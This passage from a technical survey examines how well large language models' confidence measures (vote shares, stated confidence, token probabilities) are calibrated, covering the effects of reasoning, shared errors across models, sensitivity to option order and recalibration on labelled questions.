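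The explanation doesn't hold for most models that people use in chains, because developers usually train these further with rewards or human preferences, which don't penalize overconfidence in the same way. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third that had also been trained on preferences. Writing out reasoning first made base models underconfident on grade-school mathematics, because the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up a modest share of the answers.

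### Agreement on difficult questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. The samples were collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options.

| Model | Average vote share of top answer | Top answer right | ECE | Brier |
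|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The ECE is close to the difference between the first two columns, so nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Always using the model's overall accuracy, 0.48, as the probability would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the score from the raw vote shares. The same is true for the other three rows.

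Answers with higher vote shares were still more often correct for every model, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and has no separate reasoning stage. A smaller check used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, which reasons before it replies, had an average vote share of 0.94 but was right 58% of the time, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.24. Some GPQA questions seem to have wrong answer keys, which makes all these models look more overconfident than they are.

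Ding compared the vote share with two other measures on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for the vote share, 0.32 for the confidence the model stated in words, and 0.39 for the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. The vote share also ranked the answers best, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. An average of the three rankings had an ECE of 0.13, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because averaged rankings centre on 0.5, which is close to the model's accuracy on this benchmark.

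Smaller models' stated confidence can be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

### How reasoning changes each measure of confidence

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared several measures on questions about images, scoring each by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with a prompt to reason, and in a version trained to reason.

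| Task and measure | No reasoning | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, probability of the answer's words | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mathematics, probability of "yes" when asked if correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Mathematics, vote share of ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Pet breeds, probability of the answer's words | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds, probability of "yes" when asked if correct | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
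| Pet breeds, vote share of ten samples | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Reasoning made the probability of the answer's words much less informative on both tasks. Like Damani and colleagues, Welch and colleagues think the model has already settled on its answer before writing it. To test this, they hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. On general-knowledge questions about pictures, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, almost as high as without reasoning (0.498). Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

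They describe the vote share as reliable on all four of their tasks. But on pet breeds, where reasoning adds little, the vote share's score fell by half or more and accuracy dropped slightly.

Text-only models show a similar loss of information. Zhang and Zhang (2025) report in *CoT-UQ* that the probabilities of the words in Llama 3.1-8B's answers gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.59 on five datasets after the model had reasoned. On the multi-hop questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, using the probabilities of important words in the reasoning steps raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.70 for one version of the measure. The probabilities of names and numbers in the reasoning steps therefore still reflected some of the model's uncertainty.

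*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to undo the inflation by summing over alternative reasoning without drawing new samples. The program picks at most ten influential words from one chain of thought and considers likely replacements, one word at a time. This requires little computation, but every alternative stays close to the original chain, so the program would miss a completely different line of reasoning that led to another answer.

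### Conflicting results on longer reasoning

Studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 0.129, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%). The ordinary model chose one of two high confidence ranges, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of the questions. Removing the passages where a reasoning model explored alternatives or backtracked made its calibration worse.

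Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how much o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reasoned. Going from low to high reasoning effort on GPQA raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose and the ECE got worse.

These results are compatible. Moving from no reasoning to some lets a model consider other answers and lower its confidence. Further reasoning can solve a science problem, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned, so it may only raise the model's confidence in its first guess.

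Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. The ECE on these questions equals the average confidence, and from low to high effort it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This doesn't prove that calibration got worse overall, because a model that becomes more accurate should generally become more confident, including on some questions it still gets wrong.

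Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked it to guess how confident the experts had been. Its overestimate grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Because the task was to judge other people's confidence, the result is weak evidence of how well the model judges confidence in its own answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget.

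Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning can cause overconfidence, but their main results suggest that it reduces overconfidence. On 47 trick questions, the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its accuracy by 0.49 without reasoning and by 0.245 with the most reasoning. They report expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.044 and 0.015 for these conditions, which is impossible because the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

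### Errors that samples and models share

In Ding's data, different participants often tested the same question on the same model with their own prompts. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who tested the question got a confident wrong result, with at least 80% agreement among the samples and no more than 30% of them correct. On average, only two or three participants tested each question, but sampling noise alone could hardly produce so many repeated failures.

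Different models also share errors, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%). Given how often each model picked each letter, they would have matched about 31% of the time by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choices matched in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance.

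Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, and they agree on an answer. The probability that it is right depends on how their errors are related:

| Errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong options equally likely | 0.36 | 0.16 × 1/3 = 0.053 | 0.87 |
| Independent, but 70% of joint errors match | 0.36 | 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.112 | 0.76 |
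| Both fail on the same questions, and 70% of errors match | 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.280 | 0.68 |

In the last case, agreement raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.68.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors. Weaker models outvoting the best one could be another reason, and nobody can be sure which model is best until the answers are marked.

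### Judgements that contradict each other

Models' probability judgements often also break the rules of probability, which even inaccurate probabilities can obey. In the cookie problem from Ought's tutorial, the model's probabilities for the four steps multiplied to 0.18, but it gave the whole solution a probability of 0.32. If each step's probability took the earlier steps as given, the two figures should have been equal.

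A claim should also keep the same probability when only irrelevant details of the question change. Ding tested this by shuffling the four options of 48 GPQA questions and drawing 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same majority answer in the original order and two random ones for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The exact figures need some caution, because the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and a random order should be no harder than the original.

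A vote share of 0.9 can therefore partly reflect the answer's position in the list. A program can reduce this effect by shuffling the options for every sample, which amounts to marginalizing over their order. Shuffling addresses the disagreement between orderings, but it doesn't ensure that answers with a 0.9 share are right 90% of the time. *Position* (2026) points out that a model can check many kinds of consistency by itself, but calibration requires correct answers from an outside source.

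### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

Summing over reasoning is most useful when different reasoning leads to different answers. If the reasoning text z doesn't affect the answer, p(a | z, q) is the same for every z. If that probability is 0.9, the sum is also 0.9, however many chains of thought it includes. The program has then repeated one judgement, even though the texts look like independent arguments.

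Yoon and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning seems to have changed only the confidence. They interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at successive points while it worked on a history question and made it answer immediately. It named Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose and fell as it considered and rejected Pericles. In mathematics, the reasoning probably often helps determine the answer too, because the results of Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model often can't predict its answer to a problem before it has done the reasoning.

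The masking experiment by Welch and colleagues shows that the reasoning text affects the probability of the final words. But they kept the answer fixed, so the experiment can't show whether different reasoning would have led to a different answer. A more direct test would change a step and let the model continue from there.

Chains of separate calls have an advantage here, because a later call may receive only the sub-answer from the earlier work. When Singh and Pawar altered figures between calls, many of the false figures still appeared in the final report. But in a later call, the model can still ignore a sub-answer and rely on what it learned in training.

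### Recalibrating on labelled questions

One can reply to all this that a biased vote share is still useful if the bias is regular. A developer collects questions with known answers, records how often the top answer was right at each level of agreement, and reports that frequency instead of the vote share. Suppose 200 labelled questions give these results:

| Vote share | Questions | Top answer right | Recalibrated probability |
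|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

On these questions, recalibration reduces the ECE from 0.25 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.24. The top answers stay the same, so accuracy remains at 50%. The new probabilities are estimates, each with a standard error of about 0.05.

Adjusting the vote share to match accuracy on past questions works even if the samples share errors, as long as those errors are equally common among future questions. Suppose the 100 past questions with a vote share of 0.9 included 75 ordinary ones, of which the model got 60 right, and 25 that involved a common misconception, all of which it got wrong. The program will then report 0.6 for new questions with that vote share. If half of them involve misconceptions, the top answer will be right only 40% of the time. If none do, the top answer will be right 80% of the time. No formula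 based only on the vote share can correct this, because the share is 0.9 for both kinds of question.

A new model or prompt can cause the same problem. In Ding's data, GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement were right 52% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 72% for GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought. A correction fitted to the first would give such answers probabilities about 20 points too low for the second.

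*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some evidence on how well calibration carries over to new kinds of questions. It describes a method for training models to state better-calibrated confidence. In one test, which averaged the stated confidence over the samples that agreed with the majority answer, training lowered the ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other kinds. The relative improvement was almost as large on the other kinds, but the remaining error was nearly twice as high. These figures are for stated confidence, so a correction to vote shares might carry over better or worse.

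Developers can also train the model so that its samples agree more when they are right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with one that makes agreement a better guide to correctness. This training also needs questions with known answers, so a change in the questions could cause the same difficulty.

In a chain, a developer may also want to recalibrate the sub-answers, which requires labels for the intermediate steps. In the director example, D1 had a probability of 0.40. Suppose labelled films show that a top director with this share is right 60% of the time. The simplest way to adjust the others is to divide the remaining 0.40 between D2 and D3 in their original proportions, which gives 0.233 and 0.167. The probability of France is then

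0.6 × 0.9 + 0.233 × 0.1 + 0.167 × 0.2 = 0.597

France replaces Italy as the root answer. Recalibrating a sub-answer can therefore change the root answer, and a correction based on the wrong kind of film could replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.
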